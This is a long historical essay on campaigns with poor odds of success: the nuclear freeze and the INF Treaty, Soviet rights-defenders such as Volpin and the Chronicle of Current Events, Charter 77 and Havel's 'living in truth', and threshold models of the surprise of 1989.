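The rally was the largest political demonstration in American history up to that point. President Ronald Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped instigate the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it. In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, and Reagan beat them easily. Most voters agreed with the freeze, but evidently many did not choose a president on that basis. Press coverage had already dropped off, and the United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze. The campaign merged with SANE in 1987. Small groups continued to protest, including the Plowshares activists, Christian pacifists who damage weapons and accept prison for it.

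### Who produced the INF Treaty?

On 8 December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the SS-20s and the cruise missiles at Greenham. Brookings' *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2016) calls it the most dramatic nuclear arms reduction treaty of the Cold War.

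The central bargain dated from November 1981, when Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration* quotes several officials who said the proposal's designers expected Moscow to refuse, which would allow deployment to go ahead. Thomas Graham, of the government's arms control agency, called it "a formula for stalemate". The directive that made it policy gave American negotiators no fallback position.

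The administration also needed an answer to the protests. Reagan recalled that his proposal "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". On the evening he announced it, Richard Burt of the State Department had a drink with Kaldor and told her, laughing, that the administration had got the idea from the protesters' banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20".

This is good evidence that protest influenced the American offer, but the offer was at first a way of getting the missiles deployed. Its success depended on a Soviet leader accepting it, and Wittner argues that the movement helped bring that about too. He quotes Gorbachev saying in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists, physicians and antiwar organisations. Gorbachev did often meet Western peace campaigners, but he was speaking to *The Washington Post* and had an obvious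 reason to flatter the Western public.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to study networks of scientists, physicians and other activists, including Pugwash. He concluded that they were at times crucial in encouraging moderate Soviet policies over hardline ones. His main cases were nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces, so they bear on the INF Treaty only indirectly, through missile defence. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, talks on deep nuclear cuts broke down over Reagan's missile defence plan. In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped letting that dispute block an INF agreement, so anyone who had persuaded him to worry less about missile defence helped make the treaty possible.

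Historians may never be able to tell from the documents how much such advice mattered. The conversation notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* record that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, and that two Soviet insiders, Georgy Arbatov and Eduard Shevardnadze, had stressed the importance of the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Such memories are better evidence of where ideas came from than of what would have happened without them.

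According to the publisher's description of Evangelista's book, many observers instead give Reagan's administration sole credit for ending the Cold War. They have a strong argument about the INF Treaty. A deal in 1981 would have required the Soviets to give up existing missiles in return for an American promise not to build any. The Soviets walked out of the talks when the American deployment began in 1983, but they later returned and agreed to eliminate the missiles on both sides, once the Americans had some to trade. If Washington had adopted the Freeze in 1982, the SS-20s would have stayed and the Americans would have had nothing to exchange for them.

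Soviet economic weakness explains why Gorbachev wanted better relations and lower military spending, but by itself it doesn't explain the treaty very well. His predecessors had presided over much of the same stagnation and rejected the zero option, and intermediate-range missiles were a small part of Soviet military spending.

The protests probably helped bring about the proposal to eliminate the missiles. They failed to stop the deployment, which then gave Moscow a reason to accept the proposal. A 1987 treaty would almost certainly not have happened without Gorbachev, but it might have happened without the protests, perhaps with equal limits instead of abolition. The campaigners can fairly claim some influence over the result, although it came through opponents who adopted their slogan to defeat them.

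Wittner goes further, arguing that nuclear arms control has resulted primarily from a worldwide citizens' campaign. His evidence includes a correlation, described in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, between the movement's peaks and government action. But frightening periods give the public a reason to march and governments a reason to negotiate, so the two would tend to rise together even if neither caused the other. His evidence about Reagan's language is more specific. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began repeating that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". His national security adviser later confirmed that the White House had seen the Freeze as a threat to its weapons programme and possibly to Reagan's re-election.

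### Fewer warheads and fewer treaties

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which has since been updated, estimate that it had fallen by 83%, to roughly 12,187, at the start of 2026. They note that the great majority of the reduction happened in the 1990s. By then the Cold War was over and the mass movement had largely disappeared, so it is hard to credit the marches with most of the cuts.

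The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, expects that new warheads will soon be added faster than old ones are dismantled. The number available for military use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running and is now about 9,745, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

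The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported that this left the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century. President Trump wants any replacement to include China, but China refuses.

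In May 2026 a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop more countries acquiring nuclear weapons, ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and notes that a single regional dispute had also prevented agreement at the previous two. On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed Reagan's 1982 sentence about nuclear war, which has lasted better than the agreements that followed it. They announced no arms control talks and set no timetable for their promised dialogue on nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

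### Success when nothing happens

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants for reducing nuclear risk, warned in Hear This Idea's *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War* against taking that record for granted, because "we came pretty close". Campaigners wanted this outcome, but supporters of deterrence also predicted it, and luck could have produced it without the campaigns or deterrence.

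A hypothetical calculation shows how little we can learn from the absence of nuclear war about whether the campaigns worked. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year. The chance of avoiding one for seventy years is then 0.99^70, or about 49%. If a campaign halves the annual risk to 0.5%, that chance rises to about 70%. On Yudkowsky's measure this is a gain of nearly 1.3 bits, an enormous achievement. Yet seventy years without nuclear war would be unsurprising in either case, so someone living through them could not tell from that alone whether the campaign had reduced the risk.

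Campaigners therefore have to judge their progress by what they can observe, such as missiles removed or tests stopped, though these are imperfect measures of the risk of war. An 83% cut in warheads doesn't mean an 83% cut in that risk, and around 2,100 warheads remain on high alert. Removing a few hundred missiles that can reach their targets in minutes might do more good than dismantling thousands in storage, because it gives leaders longer to find out that a warning is false.

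Gains of this kind can also be lost. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years, which is very valuable if those years would otherwise have been more dangerous, but it did not end the need for campaigning. Britain still has nuclear weapons nearly seventy years after CND was founded in 1957.

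## Soviet dissidents who did not expect to win

Very few Soviet citizens criticised their government in public. Those who did risked their jobs and often their liberty, and unlike Western peace campaigners, they could not hold mass rallies or put their demands to a vote. They met in one another's kitchens in Moscow, Leningrad and Kyiv, where they liked to drink "to the success of our hopeless cause". The historian Benjamin Nathans named his 2024 history of the movement after the toast, and the book won a Pulitzer Prize.

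### What they meant by success

David-Fox (2025) writes in *Chain Reactions* that the poet Naum Korzhavin supposedly introduced the toast to dissident circles in the early 1970s. It may have had an earlier and more literal use. In her London Review of Books review of Nathans's book, *To the Success of Our Hopeless Cause*, the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick notes that the toast was apparently a favourite in the 1950s among the conspirators of NTS, an émigré organisation dedicated to overthrowing the Soviet state.

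Most of the dissidents Nathans studied wanted the Soviet state to obey its own constitution and laws, and did not seek to overthrow it. They preferred to be called "rights-defenders" and disliked the word "dissident", which Western journalists had popularised. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *And Yet, They Persisted*, Nathans explains that nearly all of them could not imagine anyone overthrowing a government that had survived Hitler's invasion, and that they didn't want the violence they thought it would take. According to The Barents Observer's *Russia's Noble Failures*, he looked for a larger idea of success among them and found none beyond an end to official lawbreaking.

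Not all dissidents thought even this was hopeless. The physicist Yuri Orlov refused to drink to the toast, saying that if he thought the cause was hopeless, he would have spent his time on something else. Others tried to avoid both what they called "dogmatic pessimism" and "pathological optimism". Andrei Sakharov, a designer of Soviet nuclear weapons who became the best-known rights-defender, thought people needed to create ideals even when they saw no way to achieve them, because without ideals there could be no hope. Nathans quotes him in the Andrei Sakharov Foundation's *A new book*.

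Soviet dissidents' memoirs, of which Benjamin Nathans counted more than 150, are a doubtful guide to what the dissidents expected at the time. In ASEEES's *An Interview with 2025 Wayne S. Vucinich Book Prize Winner Benjamin Nathans* (2026), he recalls that some former dissidents reinterpreted their old writings in light of the Soviet collapse. When he showed Alexander Volpin a diary entry from 1959, Volpin said that it was unfinished and that he would now finish it. Letters and courtroom speeches from the 1960s are more reliable evidence.

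### Volpin's legal strategy

Volpin was a mathematical logician who wanted to create a language as free of ambiguity as mathematics. The authorities arrested him for his poems, confined him in a psychiatric hospital and exiled him to Kazakhstan. He used some of that time to read Soviet law. In ChinaTalk's *The Long Shadow of Soviet Dissent*, Nathans explains that law appealed to Volpin because a legal code is meant to set out exactly what people may do, must do and must not do, which made it the closest thing he had found to his perfect language. The Soviet constitution also promised freedom of speech, of the press and of assembly. Volpin thought life would be much better if the government did what the text required.

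Most people who heard this idea thought Volpin was mad, since they had grown up believing the constitution was just for show. Volpin replied that they were partly to blame. The government could ignore the law, he said, because so few citizens took it seriously enough to object.

In September 1965 the KGB, the Soviet security service, arrested Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel, two writers who had published satirical fiction abroad under pseudonyms. The arrests gave Volpin a test case. He called a "glasnost (openness) meeting" on Moscow's Pushkin Square on 5 December, the anniversary of the constitution, to demand an open trial. He did not argue that the writers were innocent or ask for their release.

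Between eighty and two hundred people came, most of them students, according to dissidents' estimates in Voci libere in URSS. The police detained twenty-two and soon let them go, but their institutes expelled them. People began to gather silently on the square every year. Eleven years later the KGB was still reporting on the gatherings to the party's Central Committee, in a memo titled *On the provocative demonstration by antisocial elements on Pushkin Square in Moscow* (1976).

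Nathans calls the strategy "radical civil obedience". American civil rights campaigners broke segregation laws to show that the laws were unjust, whereas the rights-defenders exercised freedoms that Soviet law already granted. Officials then had to tolerate the protest or break their own rules in front of witnesses.

When a court tried and convicted Sinyavsky and Daniel in 1966, their wives, Maria Rozanova and Larisa Bogoraz, were essential witnesses. They got into the courtroom and wrote down what people said. Their transcript circulated in samizdat, the uncensored texts that people in the Soviet bloc copied and passed on by hand. The compilers placed each day's proceedings next to the Soviet press coverage, which made the newspapers look ridiculous. Nathans later found the government's unpublished transcript and judged the wives' version about 95% accurate.

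Volpin's approach gave people plenty to do that didn't depend on changing the regime. They could attend a trial, correct a false report, sign a letter or quote the code of criminal procedure to an interrogator, and they had done the job properly whatever the verdict. Volpin and another mathematician, Vladimir Albrecht, each wrote a guide to behaving under interrogation.

But Nathans writes that the strategy "failed over and over again" in its stated aim. The courts always convicted, and the government never replied in writing to any of the dissidents' open letters. People who measured their progress by the government's response would have had little reason to keep writing them.

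### Ten minutes on Red Square

On the night of 20 August 1968, the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia to stop its reforms. Five days later, a handful of people protested against the invasion in Red Square. Men beat two of them and took the group away, and prosecutors charged them with an offence that carried up to three years' imprisonment. The demonstrators could not have expected to affect the invasion.

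The police released Natalya Gorbanevskaya, one of the protesters, that night, probably because she had two children. In a letter about the protest, which appears in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Red Square Demonstration*, she wrote that she and her friends were happy to have interrupted "the torrent of barefaced lies and the cowardly silence", if only for a moment. She drew strength from the belief that when Czechs and Slovaks thought about the Soviet people, they would think of the protesters and not only of the occupiers. Another demonstrator, Vadim Delaunay, told the court that he had always wanted to be a citizen who calmly speaks his mind, and that for 10 minutes he had been one.

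A person can achieve these aims in ten minutes. Szilard gave a similar reason for his 1945 petition, that people who object should say so even when it won't help, but he ran a much smaller risk. Frank Parkin would have classed the Red Square protest as expressive rather than instrumental. In Britain that label was a criticism because CND's members had other ways of influencing their government. It is a weaker criticism of the Soviet protesters, who had almost no other way to influence theirs.

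Protesters also had little idea how many others agreed with them. Vladimir Karasev, a physics graduate, put up a placard at Moscow University and had collected four signatures against the invasion of Czechoslovakia when security men dragged him away. He spent about three months in a mental hospital. A year later the dissidents learned that Leningrad officials had recorded seventeen acts of protest in that city alone by October 1968, but the dissidents' bulletin, the best-informed source in the country, had reported only one.

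### How the Chronicle survived its editors' arrests

The *Chronicle of Current Events*, a bulletin that first appeared in April 1968, listed searches, arrests, trials and camp conditions in a flat, factual style. The editors and a few trusted helpers typed one top copy and five carbons, then gave each to someone who would retype it and pass it on, according to *The "Chronicle" in Russian* (A Chronicle of Current Events). News from the camps reached Moscow through a chain of people who each knew only the person before them and the person after them, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group. The editors stayed anonymous and told readers never to try to trace the chain back.

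Gorbanevskaya produced the first ten issues almost alone, until the KGB arrested her in December 1969. Alexander Daniel, in *The editors*, lists the people who prepared each issue and what happened to them. They include:

| Editor | Issues | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Natalya Gorbanevskaya | 1–10 | Psychiatric confinement, 1970–72; emigrated 1975 |
| Anatoly Yakobson | 11–27 | Emigrated 1973 |
| Tatyana Khodorovich | 28–30 | Emigrated 1977 |
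| Sergei Kovalev | 28–30, 32–34 | 7 years in labour camps, 3 in internal exile |
| Tatyana Velikanova | 28–30, 32–53 | 4 years in labour camps, 5 in internal exile |
| Alexander Lavut | 31, 54–55 | 3 years in labour camps, 3 in internal exile |

The KGB arrested members of the *Chronicle*'s staff about every two years, according to NeMoskva (2024). Even so, the bulletin's coverage grew from 34 places in its first year to 233 within ten years. It had no office, printing press or bank account for the police to seize, and several people usually shared the editing, so someone who knew the work was still free after an arrest. Its editors had published 63 issues by June 1982.

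The system was vulnerable because it depended on trust. In the early 1970s the KGB won over two leading dissidents, Petr Yakir and Viktor Krasin, by exploiting their wish to lead a movement that prided itself on having no leaders. David-Fox describes this as the height of the secret police's success. The *Chronicle* stopped appearing for a time during the crackdown that followed.

### The Helsinki groups

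The movement recovered by finding a new text to hold the government to, the Helsinki Accords of 1975. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had gained recognition of the Soviet bloc's post-war borders in return for human rights promises that he thought nobody could enforce. Dissidents formed the Moscow Helsinki Group to report on whether the government was keeping those promises, and others set up similar groups in Kyiv, Tbilisi, Vilnius and Yerevan.

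This was Volpin's strategy with an important improvement. Only the Soviet government could enforce the Soviet constitution, but the United States and most of Europe had also signed the accords and could complain when Moscow broke them. The groups' findings reached Western journalists and human rights organisations, and foreign radio stations broadcast dissident material back into the Soviet Union. Nathans thinks the stations probably had tens of millions of listeners.

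For a while, new members of the Moscow group replaced those the KGB arrested. But the Soviet leadership was much more sensitive about foreign policy than about petitions, and the attention brought a harsher crackdown. Arrests and deportations shrank the group, and by about 1982 the KGB had all but destroyed the organised movement.

### Numbers, costs and friends

Nathans estimates that the core of activists probably never exceeded a thousand, in a country of 250 million. Other Soviet protest movements were far larger. Edele (2025) points out in *Moscow's rights-defenders* that about a thousand people in total signed the Moscow dissidents' letters, while the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported from their homeland, collected 120,000 signatures in 1966. The Moscow group had better access to foreign journalists, which they used on behalf of others as well as themselves.

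Dissidents commonly lost their jobs, and their children might lose any chance of university. Yuri Galanskov received seven years in the camps after helping to compile a book on the Sinyavsky–Daniel case. He died there in 1972 because officials neglected his bleeding ulcers, according to Journalism Is Not a Crime. By the 1980s the authorities had forced more than half the movement to leave the country, and most of those who remained were in labour camps or internal exile.

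Nathans also stresses that Stalin's police would have shot such people or sent them to the camps for up to twenty-five years. Sinyavsky expected his interrogators to beat him but found them astonishingly polite. Stalin's successors had given up mass terror, partly because it had killed so many senior communists, and they wanted their courts to look respectable abroad. The dissidents were brave, but their movement could last for seventeen years only because the state now preferred imprisoning its critics to killing them.

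The dissidents relied on friends for much of what an organisation would normally provide. The kitchen gatherings grew out of the socialising of the 1950s, when Nikita Khrushchev relaxed censorship and young people came to prize sincerity and loyalty. Because anyone might be an informer, activists needed companions they had known for years. Many people joined the movement because the KGB told them to inform on their friends and they couldn't bring themselves to do it. Supporters found lawyers for people on trial and helped families who had lost their breadwinner, so a prisoner had some reason to believe others would look after his children.

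Being a dissident was also fun. Dissidents drank, told jokes, had affairs and stayed up all night to finish a banned novel before the next reader came for it. People who enjoy the company don't need much hope of victory to keep taking part.

Close friends tend to be wary of strangers, which helped to keep the movement small. Volpin understood this and judged a demonstration partly by whether he saw strangers there. The burden fell unevenly. A 1972 portrait of dissident life, which Edele quotes from Nathans's book, describes a circle in which most of the men had lost their jobs and most of the women worked. Women also typed most of the samizdat. Fitzpatrick, whose father was a full-time campaigner for civil liberties in Australia, had grown up thinking of dissidence as a lifestyle choice that was "fun for natural troublemakers but tough on their families".

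### Did they help to bring down the Soviet Union?

The rights-defenders wanted a law-abiding state and a public that cared about the law. Nathans concludes that they achieved neither. The state even became less law-abiding, because its trials of dissidents had embarrassed it so much that the KGB turned to methods that needed no court, such as psychiatric confinement and forced emigration.

But he also argues that the movement undermined the regime's legitimacy. The Soviet government claimed to lead the world's most advanced society, and the dissidents showed repeatedly that it could not follow its own rules. When the system began to fail, very few of the officials who had benefited from it were willing to fight for it. Mikhail Gorbachev, who started the reforms that undid it, adopted the dissidents' terms "glasnost" and "democratisation". He wrote in his memoirs that their movement had left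 traces "in people's minds".

There are good reasons to be cautious about crediting the dissidents with Gorbachev's reforms. The KGB had crushed their movement by the time he took power in 1985, so they were in no position to press him. His main concern was the economy, about which they had said relatively little. His use of the word "glasnost" is weaker evidence of their influence than it seems, because it was already an old Russian word when Volpin used it. Nathans thinks the dismal economy probably did more to damage the regime's legitimacy than the dissidents did.

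Fitzpatrick is harder on the dissidents than Nathans, yet she suspects that he understates their importance. As an exchange student in Moscow in the 1960s, she avoided them and thought them an annoying distraction. She remembers a group standing outside the Lenin Library in the 1970s with posters written only in English, for foreign television. She now reluctantly believes that samizdat and foreign radio did much to erode educated people's faith in the system. In the late 1960s most of those she met still thought socialism was fine in principle, but in the years that followed it became embarrassing for their children to express Soviet patriotism.

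Her testimony is useful because she watched the change happen and had no wish to credit the dissidents with it. But it doesn't isolate their effect. She also mentions people's growing awareness that Westerners lived better, and how the government in 1970 brought under control *Novy Mir*, a journal that had tried to reform the system from within. The dissidents probably made the regime easier to abandon once it was in trouble, but there is much less reason to think they caused the trouble.

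The dissidents may have had a clearer but less welcome effect on the Cold War. The American diplomats Henry Kissinger and George Kennan complained that Western support for Soviet dissidents kept obstructing arms control. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, agreed that the cycle of exposure and repression had helped to wreck détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers. If they were right, the dissident movement set back arms control, which was also a cause with long odds.

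The regime's collapse did not bring the rights-defenders what they had asked for. Many thought government office was morally compromising and criticised Sakharov when he ran for the new Soviet parliament in 1989. In Czechoslovakia, by contrast, the dissident Václav Havel became president with wide support. Edele notes that Vladimir Putin's government has since changed the constitution and the laws to permit repression. Volpin's method relied on exposing the gap between what Soviet law promised and what officials did, a gap that is much narrower in today's Russia.

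### Amalrik's forecast

One dissident, Andrei Amalrik, did predict the end of the Soviet state. His essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* came out in the West in 1970 and became a bestseller. He thought a long war with China would break the regime and that the non-Russian peoples would then leave the union.

The Soviet Union did break up along national lines in 1991, but there had been no war with China. The date in the title, an allusion to George Orwell's novel, was only seven years off, mostly by luck. Amalrik deserves more credit for seeing that the state was brittle and where it would split, when most of his friends thought it was permanent.

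Experience then seemed to prove Amalrik wrong. The dissident writer Vadim Belotserkovsky (1980) called emigration a symptom of hopelessness and observed that the regime was "proving sturdier and less decrepit than many people had expected". Amalrik had written that he hoped to be rewarded for his work by witnessing the end of the Soviet state, but he died in 1980, eleven years before it ended.

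## Charter 77, Havel and the surprise of 1989

Czechoslovakia's dissidents used much the same legal strategy as the Soviet rights-defenders, and their prospects looked just as poor. One of them, the playwright Václav Havel, spent much of the twelve years after 1977 in prison or under police surveillance, then became president at the end of 1989. He had written a defence of acting without assurance of success long before his presidency seemed possible. The revolution appears to prove him right, though it isn't obvious about what, because it surprised almost everyone who took part in it.

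### A rock band on trial

In *Disturbing the Peace*, Havel recalls that the story began for him in early 1976, when a friend visiting his country house suggested that he meet Ivan Jirous. Jirous was the artistic director of the Plastic People of the Universe, a rock group that performed without official permission. Later that year the state put several musicians from the group's circle on trial.

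The musicians had no political past and wanted only to play the music they liked. Havel feared that if the state could jail such people without anyone noticing, it could go on to jail anyone who thought independently, even in private. Casey quotes this reasoning in *'The Power of the Powerless' and 'Living in Truth' in Democracy*. Communists, non-communists and others who had kept apart for years now agreed to defend the band.

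In January 1977 these new allies published Charter 77, a short document calling on the government to honour two international human rights covenants it had accepted. They offered no programme for government and denied being an opposition. The three spokesmen were Havel, the philosopher Jan Patočka and Jiří Hájek, who had been foreign minister during the reforms of 1968. By the following year the Charter had about a thousand signatories.

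The government called the Charter counter-revolutionary and tried to make the whole country condemn it. Schools and workplaces held meetings where people competed to express their disgust. Hundreds of actors, musicians and artists attended a televised meeting to sign a declaration against "renegades and traitors". The government eventually collected millions of signatures, which Havel took as evidence that the Charter was right.

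Police questioned Patočka, who was 69, almost every day. In March he went into hospital with chest pains after an eleven-hour interrogation, and he died about a week later. Police disrupted his funeral. Havel spent over four months in detention under pressure to repudiate the Charter, and came out feeling humiliated. That October a court sent three other signatories to prison but gave him a suspended sentence. Casey thinks the authorities probably wanted to discredit Havel and divide the Charter's supporters.

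Havel went back to signing letters, and in 1978 he helped set up a committee to defend people facing unjust prosecution. The police built an observation tower across the road from his house and sabotaged his heating and plumbing. In October 1979 a court sentenced members of the committee to a total of nineteen and a half years in prison, according to Judy Dempsey. Havel served almost four years. The remaining signatories kept working, and over its lifetime the Charter published several hundred documents on conditions in the country. Havel later told the Bush Center that the signatories had squabbled constantly but always found a compromise.

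### The greengrocer's sign

Between his two spells in prison, Havel wrote *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), an essay for Czechoslovak and Polish dissidents to discuss. Its main character is a greengrocer who puts a sign in his window, among the onions and carrots, with the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" His head office sent it with the vegetables. He has no interest in the slogan and his customers don't read it. By displaying it, he tells his superiors and any informers that he is obedient and should be left in peace. The slogan also spares him the shame of displaying a sign that says he obeys because he is afraid.

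Havel explained that the signs the state insists on have a combined effect, even though nobody reads them. A woman who passes the greengrocer's shop may have hung a similar slogan in her office corridor an hour earlier. Neither notices the other's sign, but both know that such signs are everywhere, which reminds them what they have to do. Each is a victim of the system and also helps to enforce it on the other.

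Havel used the phrase "living in truth" for what the greengrocer does when he takes down the slogans, refuses to vote in sham elections and says what he thinks at meetings. Havel expected the greengrocer to be punished for this. He loses his job as manager and goes to work in the warehouse for less pay. He loses his hope of a holiday in Bulgaria, and his children may lose their chance of higher education. Most of the people who punish him have nothing against him, but they are under the same pressure that he used to be under.

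Havel still considered the refusal a serious threat to the state. The greengrocer has shown his neighbours that refusing is possible, and that what looked like agreement was only habit and fear. Many people, including some officials, privately want to live more honestly, so his example may affect even those who seem to support the state. Havel called these suppressed wishes the "hidden sphere".

Havel overstated his case when he wrote that living a lie can hold the system together only if everyone does it. The Czechoslovak government survived for more than a decade with hundreds of people openly defying it. Punishing the greengrocer also shows his neighbours what happens to people who refuse, which may make them more obedient. Havel was more careful elsewhere in the essay, where he called living in truth an all-or-nothing gamble as a political strategy, said nobody could predict whether or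 when it would succeed, and described the dissidents as far from the most important influence on events.

*The Dissident*, a collection of essays on Havel, discusses another criticism, by the philosopher Ladislav Hejdánek, who was also active in the Charter. According to its editors, Forsberg and Björk, Hejdánek thought Havel focused too heavily on the self. Tomáš Hejduk, a contributor, adds that the most powerless people need help from others, however strong their own motivation. This is a fair complaint about the greengrocer story. Havel himself noted that foreign attention gave well-known dissidents some protection, and a greengrocer would not have had that protection.

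### Reasons that did not depend on winning

Shortly before his death, Patočka wrote that there are "some things worth suffering for". Havel thought this was the best explanation of why people signed the Charter. He found it hard to imagine a reasonable person taking such risks merely because they expected a reward later. Szilard and the Red Square demonstrators also had reasons to act that did not depend on success, but each needed them only for a single protest. The Charter's signatories had to live with the consequences for years, and they needed something to do during that time.

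Václav Benda, a Catholic mathematician and philosopher, proposed that dissidents who had no access to official institutions should build their own. He called this a "parallel polis", from the Greek word for a city-state. The dissidents already had samizdat books, private concerts and seminars in people's homes. Benda also imagined independent schools, news services and trade unions, and perhaps an economy. Those taking part could see results without a change of government, such as a student learning something that state schools wouldn't teach or someone reading a banned novel.

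Official institutions sometimes changed too. In Poland, where dissidents ran a "flying university" of unofficial lectures, professors at the state universities began adding forbidden subjects to their courses. But Havel worried that a parallel polis might become a refuge for people who had stopped caring about everyone else. He insisted that it made sense only as a way of taking responsibility for the whole society.

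Havel wrote that signing the Charter had also immediately brought near-strangers close together, though he wondered whether the feeling came only from facing a common threat and would fade when the threat did.

Havel's essay helped some activists continue. Zbigniew Bujak, a Polish trade unionist, told Havel's translator that it reached activists at the Ursus factory in 1979, when other people thought they were crazy and they had begun to doubt the point of their work. He said it kept their spirits up until August 1980, when they discovered that management was afraid of them. Bujak told this story as a member of a movement that had succeeded, and activists who read the essay but gave up anyway were less likely to be asked about it.

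Havel returned to the subject of hope in 1985 and 1986, in a book-length interview with Karel Hvížďala, a Czech journalist living in West Germany. Neither could visit the other, so they worked by underground mail, according to The New York Review of Books. Havel had been out of prison for only a few years, and conditions in Czechoslovakia still seemed hopeless. In a passage reproduced in the Havel Center's *Disturbing the Peace*, he distinguished optimism, the belief that something will turn out well, from hope, "the certainty that something makes sense, regardless of how it turns out". Hope allows people to work for something because it is good. He thought it was deepest in the least promising situations and came from "elsewhere", though he did not claim to know more about its source.

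Activists still quote this passage, often mentioning what happened next. Loeb's *The Impossible Will Take a Little While* (2026), an essay for Americans worried about their democracy, points out that Havel wrote these words three years before the dictatorship unexpectedly fell. Loeb concludes that the seemingly impossible can happen very quickly if people keep acting. That may be true, but it is a reason for optimism, which Havel carefully distinguished from hope. His definition of hope would hold even if the regime had lasted another twenty years.

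Because this kind of hope doesn't depend on the outlook, bad news can't destroy it, but bad news also gives the hopeful person no reason to change course. Someone choosing between two plans still has to estimate which is more likely to work.

### Why almost nobody saw it coming

In October 1986, at a seminar in southern Germany, the Czech émigré Pavel Tigrid predicted that Havel would become president. A listener recalls in Hungarian Review's *Havel na Hrad* that Tigrid was obsessed with the idea and that it seemed totally unbelievable. In 1989, Poland's communists lost an election, East Germany opened the Berlin Wall and a student demonstration in Prague on 17 November set off a revolution. Havel became president before the end of the year.

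The people who took part were as surprised as anyone. The economist Timur Kuran cites a survey of East Germans taken a few months after the Wall opened. About three quarters said the peaceful revolution had surprised them completely, and only about one in twenty said they had expected it a year earlier. People tend to exaggerate how much they foresaw, so the survey may understate the surprise.

Kuran explains the surprise by preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view one doesn't hold because of social or political pressure. Havel's greengrocer does this every day. If most people dislike their government but pretend to support it, each sees only everyone else's pretence. They conclude that they are nearly alone and that the government is secure, so they keep pretending. But if enough people lose their fear, open opposition can grow very fast, because each person who joins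 makes it easier for the next.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published an example that shows how much the outcome can depend on one person. In it, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before he or she will join in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts protesting, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting.

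If the person whose threshold is 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still protest, but nobody else would join a lone protester, so the protest would end with one participant.

| Number already protesting | Number willing to protest, first crowd | Number willing to protest, second crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 | 51 | 51 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |

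A protest grows as long as more people are willing to protest than are already doing so. The two crowds behave differently only when exactly one person is protesting, because a second person will then join in the first crowd but not in the second. Their average thresholds are nearly equal, at 49.5 and 49.51, but an observer would see a popular uprising in the first square and a lone eccentric in the second.

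If the second crowd had one more dissident willing to protest whatever others did, it would have two protesters. Anyone with a threshold of 2 would then join, and everyone else would follow. But if all the bystanders had thresholds of 3 or more, nobody else would join. Nobody in the square could tell beforehand which kind of crowd it was.

A cause can therefore look hopeless when it isn't, if enough people are hiding their discontent. A country full of secret sympathisers looks much like one where people don't mind their government, because in both a few dissidents protest and everyone else stays at home. Opinion polls may not help, because people who are afraid of informers will be careful with pollsters too. Kuran's account makes sense of the surprise of 1989, but dissidents can't use it to tell in advance whether others will join them.

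Ondřej Krása, another contributor to *The Dissident*, finds two senses of living a lie in Havel's work. One is deliberate pretence, and the other is being seduced by a quiet life and consumer comforts, such as a holiday in Bulgaria. Only people who are pretending have a hidden opinion that a protest could bring out.

People's thresholds also depend on how dangerous it is to protest. Soviet tanks had crushed movements in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and by 1989 Gorbachev had made clear that he would not send them again. Much of the earlier fear was well founded, so someone who thought in 1978 that an uprising would fail may have been right at the time.

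Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern offer a rival account of East Germany, arguing that people took to the streets because they overestimated their chances. Lohmann, a political scientist, considers their survey data inadequate. Their claim and Kuran's could both be true, since people who thought a revolution impossible in 1988 may have become overconfident once they saw the crowds.

Historians and participants also disagree about who deserves the credit for 1989. The New York Review of Books notes that Poles and Catholics tend to emphasise the Polish pope, while Germans and Hungarians emphasise the Hungarian reformers who let East Germans escape across their border. The Albert Einstein Institution's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* emphasises mass demonstrations and departures. In *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany*, Kopstein argues that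 workers did most of the resisting over the long run, and that intellectuals were few and mostly controlled by the security services.

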